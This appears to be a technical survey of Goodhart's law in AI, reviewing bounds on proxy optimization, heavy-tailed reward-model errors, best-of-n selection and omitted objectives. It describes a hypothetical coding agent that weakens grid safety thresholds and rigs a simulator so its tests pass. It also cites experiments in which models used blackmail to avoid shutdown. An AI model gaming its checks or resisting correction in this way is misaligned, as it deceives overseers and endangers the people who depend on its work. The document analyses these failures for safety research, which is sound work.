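$$I(V;U)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\mathrm{att}}}\;D\!\left(v^\dagger\,\Big\|\,\bar v+\frac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

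The left side is the mutual information between the true value and the proxy. Designers who describe their wishes in a message of fixed length need at least this many bits. On the right, $\bar v$ is the primordial value and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true value that such blind optimization achieves. $D(a\,\|\,b)$ is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability $a$ and one that does so with probability $b$. Attainability, $p_{\mathrm{att}}$, is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the worlds it might find itself in.

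The proof is easier to follow in a toy version, where each outcome is safe with a small probability $p$, independently of all others, and attainable with probability $1/L$. The designers must fix the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. This is like dealing the outcomes at random into $L$ piles and then making only one pile attainable. The agent then takes the outcome in that pile that scores highest on the proxy.

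To be safe with probability $v$, the agent needs a proxy that ranks a safe outcome highest in about a fraction $v$ of the piles. A blind choice from a pile is safe with probability $p$, and raising this to $v$ takes at least $D(v\,\|\,p)$ bits. Outcomes are independent across piles, so information about one pile doesn't help with the others, and the designers must convey at least $L\cdot D(v\,\|\,p)$ bits in total. Because $D$ is convex in $v$, making the choice safer in some piles than in others can't lower this total.

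If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the target is 90% safety, each pile requires about 8.5 bits. With a million piles, the designers need 8.5 million bits, or roughly a megabyte. Each time a person judges which of two outputs is better, the designers get at most one bit, so they would need at least 8.5 million comparisons, which is a lot of work but not impossible.

Marklund and colleagues reach much larger totals with the example of a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The risk of a catastrophic blackout rises while the score improves. The designers could forbid this if they thought of it, but they can't list every such failure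 in advance. An outcome here is the full record of future requests, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a plan for every contingency might take millions or billions of terabytes.

The terabyte estimate is right only if safe records are extremely rare. By the paper's own formula, the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome depends on the fraction of outcomes that are safe. If one record in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough, however long the records are. Safe records may be rare enough to justify the estimate if nearly every possible record is gibberish, but the estimate then depends on that assumption.

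The assumption that outcomes are independent matters even more. People judge outcomes by kind. For example, a grid that keeps running is good, whichever of countless logs it produces. Marklund and colleagues extend their theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value. A group's attainability is the probability that the agent can reach at least one of its members. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all, which would leave the bound almost unchanged. But suppose a group has ten million members, each attainable with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others. The agent can then reach at least one of them with a probability of 99.995%, and the bound in the earlier example falls from 8.5 million bits to 8.5. That much information may still not be enough, because the proxy must also recognize the safe group in unfamiliar circumstances,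 where a learned proxy is most likely to be wrong.

### Why some optimization can still help

With a limited number of bits, a fully optimizing agent may do worse than an ignorant one. Marklund and colleagues prove that a weaker optimizer can do better than both, and call this Goldilocks' law. They start from the best policies available without information and shift probability towards higher proxy scores with the Boltzmann formula. Its derivative at $k=0$ shows what the first small step achieves:

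$$\frac{d}{dk}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_k}[V]\;\Big|_{k=0}=\mathrm{Cov}_p(U,V)$$

If the proxy and true value are positively correlated under the reference, a little optimization raises true value. In their proof, Marklund and colleagues construct a proxy by adding independent noise to a small multiple of the true value. Shrinking the multiple reduces the information the proxy contains, so it can meet any limit on the number of bits. Its average covariance with the true value still stays positive, as long as some of the starting policies have higher true value than others.

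In the railway junction example, the effect of optimization depends on the starting point. If the crash is rare at first, the covariance is positive and true value rises before it collapses, but if all four settings are equally likely, the covariance is $-0.01$ and even the slightest optimization does harm. Goldilocks' law guarantees only that, for any number of bits, there is some proxy and some strength that improve on the starting point. The gain may be tiny, and the law doesn't specify which strength to use.

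### The argument for limiting optimization

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. Their argument has five premises:

1. Training never produces a system that satisfies its objective exactly. The network can't represent the ideal behaviour perfectly, the data are finite, and the training algorithm stops short of the optimum.
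2. The objective is itself inaccurate, because human preferences are vague, inconsistent and different from person to person.
3. Under strong optimization, these gaps plausibly cause true value to fall.
4. Nobody can tell in advance where the fall will begin, since there is no formula for the true goal against which to measure the error.
5. A capable agent can score higher if it keeps running, acquires resources and avoids correction, so people may be unable to reverse the damage.

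Training is imperfect, which partly undercuts the worst-case theorems, because they assume an optimizer that maximizes its proxy perfectly in the limit. A system that falls short of its objective may also fail to find the spikes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually stop training a system before they deploy it, and that the deployed system doesn't explicitly optimize an objective over outcomes, although it might behave as if it did. Neth notes that philosophers dispute whether AI systems can be modelled as maximizing a utility function.

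Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran AI models repeatedly on the same tasks to measure how much of their error varied randomly between runs and how much was consistent bias. In every task and frontier model they measured, failures became more random the longer a model reasoned and acted. The effect of model size on this randomness varied between experiments. Random failures look less like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but the consistent error can still grow while the random share grows. A system that doesn't optimize can also be part of a process that does, such as best-of-n selection among its answers.

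It is also hard to dispute that objectives are inaccurate, but many inaccuracies cause little regret, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that true value will fall. Maier and colleagues call this a "plausible default" because an error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They rely on theorems by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, which cover particular probability distributions, and on a judgement about which distributions are realistic. As with Cross and colleagues' spikes, showing that a ruinous error is possible does not show that training tends to produce it.

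Uncertainty about where the fall begins matters less if people can correct the objective as they go. Marklund and colleagues' theorem assumes that the designers specify the proxy once, at the start. They suggest that an agent could do better by receiving feedback on its behaviour, asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and inferring from its surroundings what people want. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) find that interaction with people can in theory guarantee an improvement, if designers implement it correctly. Raising the optimizer's strength gradually may also give an operator who counts crashes enough warning to stop before the collapse. At the junction where crashes start out at one in a million, they occur about once in 2,200 runs at $k=50$ and in 6% of runs at $k=100$.

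This works only if the first failures are survivable and the system accepts correction. Maier and colleagues dispute the second condition. They claim that agents will tend to resist correction, and cite controlled experiments in which models used blackmail to avoid shutdown. How far their claim applies depends on whether a system pursues a stable goal over a long period. An agent whose only goal is to finish its current task has less to gain from staying in operation afterwards. But designers can't rely on this if they train agents for ever longer tasks.

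The conclusion is hard to apply in practice, even for someone who accepts all five premises. Maier and colleagues propose stopping optimization early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity. But nobody can tell how large the margin is without locating the point where true value starts to fall. Cross and colleagues suggest a different limit, using quantilizers, which choose at random from a top-scoring fraction of actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

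## Why the tails of the error decide what selection achieves

The catastrophic proxies above have their errors exactly where they do the most damage. A gentler assumption is that the error is noise. Draw an output from the reference behaviour, let $V$ be its true value and $X$ its error, and suppose that

$$U=V+X$$

where $V$ and $X$ are independent, so that the proxy is as likely to overrate a good output as a bad one. What strong selection achieves then depends on the tails of the error, meaning how quickly errors become less probable as they get larger.

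### Normally distributed error

Let $V$ be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $X$ be normal with mean 0 and variance $v$. An output worth $V$ needs an error of $u-V$ to reach the score $u$, so among outputs with that score the density of true value is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{V^2}{2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(u-V)^2}{2v}\right)$$

Completing the square in $V$ gives another normal distribution, with mean

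$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{u}{1+v}$$

At $v=0.1$, each extra point of score is worth 0.91 points of true value.

For best-of-n, let $m_n$ be the average of the largest of $n$ standard normal numbers. The scores have standard deviation $\sqrt{1+v}$, so the winning score averages $m_n\sqrt{1+v}$ and the winner's true value averages

$$\frac{m_n\sqrt{1+v}}{1+v}=\frac{m_n}{\sqrt{1+v}}$$

A perfect proxy would pick the best of the $n$ candidates, which is worth $m_n$ on average. Selection thus secures a fixed fraction, $1/\sqrt{1+v}$, of the attainable gain. The fraction is 95% at $v=0.1$ and 71% at $v=1$, where the error varies as much as the true value does. At $v=0.1$ the averages are:

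| $n$ | True value of the best candidate | True value of the chosen one | Regret | Score of the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.47 | 0.07 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.39 | 0.12 | 2.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.09 | 0.15 | 3.40 |

Regret grows without limit, though slowly, and true value never falls. So stronger selection increases regret here but does no net harm.

### The optimizer's curse

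With 1,000 candidates, the chosen one scores 0.31 above its true value, even though the errors average zero at every level of true value. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one that was overestimated, and so is disappointed on average.

Disappointment is how far the chosen option falls short of its estimate, and regret is how far it falls short of the best option available. If three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Whoever picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average but will have no regret, because no option was better.

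The remedy is Bayesian shrinkage, which replaces each score with the expected true value given that score, $U/(1+v)$ in this example. If the prior (the assumed distribution of true values) is right, the shrunken estimate is correct on average even for the chosen option. Shrinkage here reduces every score by the same proportion, so it corrects the estimates without changing which option is chosen.

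Shrinking estimates toward the prior mean can change which option is chosen when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while an option that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.1 shrinks to 1.8 and is the better bet. If the prior is too wide, the shrunken estimates are still too high. For example, if the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the error variance is 1, the right estimate is a fifth of the score. The shrunken estimate is half the score, or 2.5 times the right estimate.

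### What a very high score implies

Normal distributions have thin tails. We can see the effect of thicker tails by comparing an output worth 1 with an output worth 0. The output worth 0 scores $u$ if its error is $u$, while the output worth 1 needs an error of only $u-1$. If $f$ is the density of the error, then by Bayes' rule a score of $u$ multiplies the odds that an output is worth 1 rather than 0 by $f(u-1)/f(u)$. The table gives this factor for a normal error with standard deviation 1, a Laplace (two-sided exponential) error with scale 1, and a power-law error whose density falls as $x^{-4}$.

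| Score | Normal | Laplace | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | $10^{43}$ | 2.7 | 1.04 |

With normal error, a score of 10 is almost proof that the output is good. With Laplace error, a score of 100 is no better evidence than a score of 3. With power-law error, a score of 100 is much worse evidence than a score of 3, because an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99.

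Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the corresponding result for best-of-n when true value has an upper and a lower limit and the error is independent of it. As $n$ grows, normal error lets true value approach its maximum, and Laplace error lets it rise to a plateau. Heavy-tailed error eventually brings it back to the reference average, so if any amount of selection helps, some finite $n$ is best. (The proof also assumes that the slope of $-\log f$ approaches a limit, which is infinite for normal error, positive for Laplace error and zero for heavy tails.)

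True value need not have an upper limit for this to happen. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider outputs that score at least $t$, and assume that:

- $V$ and $X$ are independent, and $V$ has a finite mean.
- $X$ is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. For large $x$, the sum of two independent errors exceeds $x$ about twice as often as a single error does.
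- $V$ has a sufficiently lighter tail than $X$. For some $p>1$, the ratio $t^p\,P(V>t)/P(X>t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows.

Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid U\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

Under these conditions, nearly all very high scores come from outputs with ordinary true value and a huge error. The third condition makes an enormous true value much rarer than an enormous error. Under a subexponential distribution, one huge error is also more likely than a fairly large true value combined with a fairly large error. For ordinary values of $V$, the tail of $X$ is so flat that $P(X\ge t-V)$ hardly depends on $V$, so a very high score carries almost no information about true value.

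Kwa and colleagues also prove that expected true value rises without limit as the threshold rises if the tails of $X$ are light enough that $P(X>t+1)/P(X>t)$ goes to zero. The result also requires that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that $V$ has a finite mean and no upper limit.

### Weak, strong and benign forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law by the correlation between proxy and true value among the top-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of outputs, as $\alpha$ shrinks. It is near zero in the weak form and negative in the strong one. Their main theorems assume independence and cover these cases:

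- When $V$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation is exactly zero beyond some point. If the error averages 0.1, true value stops at 0.90.
- When both are normal, the correlation fades to zero very slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi class this case as benign, because true value keeps rising.
- When $V$ is uniform and the error density falls as $x^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>3$ (and not exactly 4), the correlation becomes negative.
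- When both have power-law tails with exponents above 3, the correlation approaches 1 if true value has the heavier tail and becomes negative if the error has a sufficiently heavier one.

In the uniform case with power-law error, strong selection can achieve almost nothing even when the proxy correlates almost perfectly with true value. With $\beta=3.5$ and a smallest possible error of 0.01, the correlation is 0.999. True value averages 0.5 without selection and 0.98 among the top 1 in 150 outputs by proxy score, but only 0.64 among the top 1 in 230,000 and 0.52 among the top 1 in 36 million.

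El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this case strong, although true value falls back towards 0.5 and never below it. By Majka and El-Mhamdi's definition it is weak, because they reserve "strong" for cases where expected true value sinks to its minimum.

### High scores at almost no divergence

Training with a KL penalty leads to the Boltzmann formula, which weights each output by $e^{kU}=e^{kV}e^{kX}$. When $V$ and $X$ are independent, the two factors separate, and true value rises exactly as much as it would if the optimizer had maximized $V$ itself with the same $k$. The error only adds divergence. In the normal example, true value rises by $k$ at a divergence of $k^2(1+v)/2$, of which $k^2v/2$ comes from the error.

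Kwa and colleagues prove that true value rises without limit as the KL penalty shrinks to zero if $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, $V$ has no upper limit, $U$ has a continuous distribution, and an optimal policy exists at every penalty. The last condition fails when the average of $e^{kX}$ is infinite, which happens with Laplace error once $k$ is large enough and with heavy-tailed error for every positive $k$.

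What can happen with heavy tails is easy to construct. Choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above it to a small number $p$, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The average score rises by about $pt$ or more, while the divergence is at most about

$$p\,\log\frac{p}{P(U>t)}$$

For a heavy-tailed $U$, $-\log P(U>t)$ grows more slowly than $t$. A higher threshold with a smaller $p$ can therefore raise the average score while lowering the divergence. If $P(U>t)=t^{-3}$, for example:

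| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 150,000 | 0.005 |

The last policy acts like the reference 99.99% of the time, so the average true value barely changes unless $V$ is also heavy-tailed. If the scores were sub-Gaussian with scale $s$, the KL bound would limit the gain at this divergence to about $0.1s$.

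If $U$ is heavy-tailed with a finite mean and $V$ is light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, but a true value at most negligibly above that policy's. This result doesn't require independence. It applies to language models because adding a given word to a text always produces the same new text, and the score depends only on the finished text.

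Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, but by catastrophe they mean a return to the reference average, while Cross and colleagues mean the worst possible outcome. Kwa and colleagues' theorem proves only that such policies exist. They think training is more likely to increase the proxy score and the divergence together, which could still raise true value.

Best-of-n can't exploit heavy tails as efficiently, since it makes no output more than $n$ times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the probability of a score above $x$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$, the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of $\log n$. The paper also shows that a penalty based on Rényi divergence can limit the score where a KL penalty fails.

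Designers could instead put a ceiling on the reward, which would rule out the KL construction. But best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so an increasing transformation of them has no effect on it. Clipping rewards can also distort the goal. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with clipped rewards would treat all losses beyond the clipping point as equally bad.

### Errors that depend on true value

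Independence between error and true value is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors seem to violate it. A reward model may score ordinary essays accurately but give inaccurate scores to the strange ones that strong optimization produces. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments at OpenAI in which true value fell as researchers kept optimizing against small reward models. Independent, light-tailed error can't explain this fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on true value.

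Assuming that the error is independent of $V$ also rules out net harm. The chance of scoring above $t$ is then $P(X\ge t-V)$, which never decreases as $V$ increases. A rule that favours high scores therefore can't lower average true value below the reference, however heavy the tails are. This guarantee no longer holds if the error can depend on $V$.

Light tails no longer ensure success either, even if the error still averages zero at every level of true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, $V$ is standard normal. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise zero. Nearly all very high scores come from the noisy middle group, and the true value of the selected outputs approaches 1, the top of that group, as selection gets stronger, although the paper gives the limit as 0. If the error were equally noisy everywhere, their true value would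 rise without limit. Making the proxy perfectly accurate about the best outputs makes strong selection worse, because a large positive error can no longer raise those outputs' scores.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version for normal errors whose spread varies continuously with a bounded true value. If the spread is greatest at a single level of true value, the true value of the best-of-$n$ output converges to that level as $n$ grows. Selection therefore does net harm when bad outputs have the noisiest scores. In one of their simulations, selection failed this way even though the proxy ranked pairs of outputs correctly up to 83% of the time.

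The case of right and wrong answers has a simple formula. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers normal with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with $n$ and eventually falls to zero. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

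$$n^*=e^{d^2/2},\qquad d=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

A modest difference in spread can determine whether the fall matters in practice. Suppose the means differ by 1 and $\sigma_c=1$. The formula gives about 7 samples if $\sigma_w=1.5$, but about 270,000 if $\sigma_w=1.2$.

Majka and El-Mhamdi study two kinds of dependence. In one, $V$ and $X$ are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, and they assume $a>b$. For a high threshold $m$, they find

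$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U>m]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

so true value keeps rising, and this case is benign too. The assumption $a>b$ matters. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, the coefficient is −0.25 and true value falls without limit, although both tails are light. In that case, though, the proxy is negatively correlated with true value from the start, so it is not slightly wrong.

Their other example is strong even by their stricter definition. $V$ is exponential with mean 1, and for $x\ge\eta$ the error satisfies

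$$P(X>x\mid V)=\exp\left(-V\left[(x/\eta)^{b-1}-1\right]\right)$$

where $b$ is now a shape parameter. Low-value outputs tend to have the largest errors, and the error as a whole has a power-law tail. Among outputs scoring above a large $m$, true value averages about $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, which goes to zero, the minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that lighter tails (a larger $b$) make the decline faster. This is true at a given score, but not at a given selection pressure. The same expression approximates the fraction of outputs that score above $m$, so among the top 1 in 1,000, true value averages about 0.001 whatever $b$ is.

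### Whether real reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts that a Llama chat model had written. Most distributions looked roughly normal. The distribution of Starling's scores for random strings was ambiguous, but such strings poorly represent what a language model writes.

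They also searched for strings that would get extreme scores from Starling. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats from the Llama model and gain only about 0.02 points of reward, so it would be a poor way to exploit the proxy. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but can't establish it, since there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings and, in unusual cases, a score can be light-tailed even when its error is heavy-tailed.

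More recent measurements indicate that unequal spread may be the more common problem. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. In 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher average score but wrong answers had a larger variance. If scores are normally distributed, selection eventually fails under this pattern.

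But "eventually" can mean after a very large number of samples. With one of these reward models, increasing the number of samples from 32 to 8,192 raised average accuracy from 33% to 39%, but lowered it from 16% to 5% on the subset of problems where more selection did harm.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using public sets of 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. For three of those reward models, choosing the top-scoring answer of 32 was 8 to 17 percentage points less accurate than choosing at random.

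The other 59 combinations could still fail under stronger selection. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores has little effect until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$, so 32 answers provide almost no information about flaws much rarer than 1 in 32. In their simulations, heavy-tailed errors from a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom caused no decline in true value by $n=512$, although their theorem guarantees an eventual decline.

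## What happens when the objective misweights or omits something valued

The error in a proxy is often systematic rather than random. A hospital's targets may give too much weight to short waiting times compared with good treatment, or leave out good treatment altogether. Such errors matter because resources are limited, so more of one good thing usually means less of another. Wrong weights often do little harm. The harm from an omission depends on how far the optimizer can reduce the omitted thing and how much people need the last remaining amount of it.

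### Wrong weights

Suppose that an outcome $x$ lists the amounts of several goods and that true value is $w\cdot x$, where the weights $w$ form an arrow of length 1. The optimizer can reach any point within a distance $R$ of the origin, so $R$ measures its strength in the sense of resources. The proxy is $u\cdot x$, where $u$ also has length 1 but points in a direction that is off by an angle $d$. The optimizer goes as far as it can in the direction $u$, to the point $Ru$, which gives

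$$V=R\cos d,\qquad \text{regret}=R(1-\cos d)\approx\frac{Rd^2}{2}$$

with $d$ in radians in the approximation. At 10 degrees the regret is 1.5% of the best attainable value. If two goods are equally valuable and the proxy gives one of them 50% more weight than the other, the angle is 11 degrees and the regret 1.9%.

Regret grows with $R$, but so does true value. At an angle of 10 degrees, raising $R$ from 10 to 1,000 increases regret from 0.15 to 15 and true value from 9.8 to 985. The optimizer does net harm only if true value was already within 1.5% of its maximum before the optimizer acted.

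The regret is far below the general limit of twice the largest error, which is 35% here. At the best point, the edge of the feasible region runs at right angles to the direction in which true value increases fastest, so a small step along the edge loses almost no true value. Wrong weights move the optimizer's choice along the edge by a distance proportional to $d$, so the loss is proportional to $d^2$.

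This protection depends on a curved edge. If a fixed budget instead buys either of two goods at the same price, the edge is a straight line, and the optimizer spends everything on the good with the higher weight. When the two goods are almost equally valuable, a tiny error in the weights can switch the whole budget from one to the other. The table compares the round region with the worst case for the straight edge.

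| Angle between proxy and true value | Regret, round region | Largest regret, straight edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.015% | 3.4% |
| 5° | 0.4% | 16% |
| 10° | 1.5% | 30% |
| 20° | 6% | 53% |

Small errors still cause small losses on a straight edge, but the loss is roughly proportional to the error instead of its square. An error can also cause no loss, because the best choice can stay at the same end of the line. If one good is worth three times as much as the other, it is best to buy only that good, and the proxy leads to the same choice unless it understates the ratio by more than a factor of three. Beyond that point, the loss jumps from zero to two thirds of the attainable value.

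Cross and colleagues study the worst result that can follow when a proxy rises with everything people value but may trade those things off in any way. The worst case depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states where raising one attribute means lowering another. Suppose the feasible region is bounded. Then some proxy of this kind leads every optimizer in the family they study to push true value to $\eta$ or below if and only if some state on the frontier has true value $\eta$ or less.

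One half of the proof shows that an optimizer can't end up anywhere worse than the worst frontier state, because the proxy rises with every attribute and its maximum therefore lies on the frontier. For the other half, Cross and colleagues take a bad frontier state and construct a proxy whose highest attainable contour touches the feasible region only there. They can do this because no other feasible state is at least as good in every attribute.

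In one example, an AI system runs a restaurant and is meant to provide both many meals and high customer satisfaction. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but satisfy customers less. Some proxy that increases with both attributes still leads the system to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. But such a proxy has to be extreme. If the trade-off frontier between meals and satisfaction is a quarter circle and the proxy is a weighted sum, the weight on meals must be about 50 times the weight on satisfaction to push satisfaction below 2% of its maximum.

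An optimizer can reach the worst state only if that state lies on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues call possible but not very natural. The restaurant could serve no meals and satisfy nobody, but no proxy that rewards both meals served and satisfaction would lead an optimizer to that state.

### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, models a proxy objective that omits some of what people value. In the model, a state $s$ lists the amounts of $L$ attributes that people value, and each attribute has a lower bound. A state is feasible if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ measures resource use. True value and resource use are both continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and is continuous and strictly increasing in those. Stronger optimization here means maximizing the proxy more completely.

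Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles at some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound in that state. Otherwise the optimizer could still raise the score by slightly lowering one of those attributes and spending the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its true value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can total at most 100. The best ranking sets each to 5, for a true value of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, full optimization raises both to 7.1 and leaves nothing for diversity or well-being, so the true value is 14.1. This 29% loss matches the angle formula's result for 45 degrees. A site that started with revenue and engagement at 2 and the other two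 at 6 would have had a true value of 16, so the optimizer does net harm.

Their second theorem concerns unlimited loss. It uses the condition that for every number $v$, the set

$$\{s:\;C(s)\le 0\ \text{ and }\ V(s)\ge v\}$$

is compact, which means closed and bounded. In other words, anyone who keeps moving in one direction eventually runs out of resources or reaches states worth less than $v$. Diminishing returns can make this true. The condition holds exactly when, for every $v$, every incomplete proxy and every attribute it omits, a low enough bound on that attribute ensures that optimization eventually brings true value down to $v$ or below.

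Compactness leads to loss because it ensures that one of the states worth at least $v$ has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the optimizer can lower the omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score. The new state scores higher than every state worth at least $v$, so a complete optimizer must end up at a state worth less than $v$.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that the website meets the conditions of this theorem, but the sum of squares breaks one of their assumptions because pushing diversity below zero uses resources instead of freeing them. The optimizer therefore stops at zero, and the loss stays at 29%.

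Both theorems assume that every attribute competes for resources with those in the proxy, but some good things are by-products. A bakery that cares only about selling bread also fills the street with a pleasant smell, and it would gain nothing by removing the smell. An optimizer has a reason to eliminate an omitted attribute only if doing so raises its score.

### How much people need the last of it

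Even when an omitted attribute ends up at its lower bound, the harm may be tiny or enormous. Suppose that the optimizer divides 10 units of a resource between $x$ and $y$, and that the proxy is $x$ alone. Consider two possible true values:

$$V_1=x+0.01\ln y,\qquad V_2=x-\frac{0.01}{y}$$

The omitted good has a weight of 0.01 in both. Near $y=1$, a small change in $y$ has the same effect on either one, so designers who tested its importance there could not tell them apart. The optimizer pushes $y$ as low as it can, with these results:

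| Lowest possible $y$ | $V_1$ achieved | $V_2$ achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.88 | 9.80 |
| 0.01 | 9.94 | 8.99 |
| 0.001 | 9.93 | 0.00 |
| 0.000001 | 9.86 | −9,990 |

The best attainable values are 9.94 and 9.80. At $y=0.000001$, the logarithmic term is about −0.14, while the other term is −10,000. Both true values fall without limit as the lowest possible $y$ approaches zero, so a theorem about unlimited loss applies to both. But $V_1$ reaches zero only at a $y$ of about $10^{-434}$, which has no practical meaning.

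Oxygen in a room behaves more like the second case. Nobody notices a small change from the normal level, but no amount of comfortable furniture makes up for having none. Leaving such a good out of the objective looks like a small error in ordinary conditions but becomes a huge one in the conditions the optimizer produces.

### When an omission does net harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when optimizing a proxy goes wrong. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough. The example of happiness and beauty satisfies compactness, but the optimizer slightly improves a world that starts with 2 units of each because beauty can't fall below zero.

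Compactness is too strong because it excludes every true value that has a minimum. If no state is worth less than some number $v$, the requirement $V(s)\ge v$ rules nothing out. The set in the condition then contains everything that $C$ allows, including states with attributes pushed down forever, and so it isn't compact. Neth makes the point by replacing $x+y$ in the example with

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+y)}}$$

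which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order. A world that starts with 3 units of each good still gets worse, falling from 0.998 to 0.986, although compactness fails.

This second objection shows that compactness is the wrong test for ordinary harm. It doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem is about unlimited loss, and a true value with a minimum can't fall without limit.

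Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its lower bound today, and every feasible state where it sits at that bound is worse than the present one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that full optimization pushes every omitted attribute to its lower bound. Minimal Balance therefore implies regret, and Actual Balance implies net harm. Neth calls regret "ideal proxy loss" and measures net harm as "actual proxy loss", the value of the starting state minus the value achieved. Actual proxy loss is negative when optimization helps.

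Ideal proxy loss is also the most that designers should give up to find out the true value and maximize it instead. In the happiness example with a resource limit of 20, measuring beauty is worthwhile if it reduces value by less than 2.4 units.

Both conditions still hold under changes of scale that would make compactness fail. Actual Balance depends only on how people rank the states, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. But assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, because if the optimizer is certain to minimize an attribute, claiming that every state without it is worse than today amounts to claiming that optimization will do harm. Neth supports Actual Balance on the grounds that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that things people can't measure contribute a lot to its value.

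Actual Balance can also stop holding as the optimizer gains resources. In a world that starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, it holds at a resource limit of 20 but not at 80. True value in this example is the sum of the two, so enough extra happiness makes up for the lost beauty. With $V_2$ and a lowest possible $y$ of 0.000001, the optimizer would need about 10,000 more units of $x$ to make up for the loss. Whether stronger optimization removes or deepens the harm therefore depends largely on whether more of the measured goods can replace the omitted one.

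Both theorems describe the long run, but optimization may help at first. Suppose the happiness–beauty world starts with 1 unit of happiness and 4 of beauty, and the limit is again 20. At that starting point, an extra unit of resources produces eight times as much happiness as beauty. Maximizing happiness raises true value from 5 to 6.6, the highest attainable, before lowering it to 4.2. The proxy was right at first but became wrong as each additional unit of happiness required more resources.

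Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy for this reason. If the proxy always includes the attributes that currently yield the most value per unit of resources, and the optimizer wastes nothing, small steps will improve the world. People must make each update before the optimizer goes too far. If the optimizer can also hold all attributes outside the proxy constant, a proxy that always includes the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value leads to the best attainable state.

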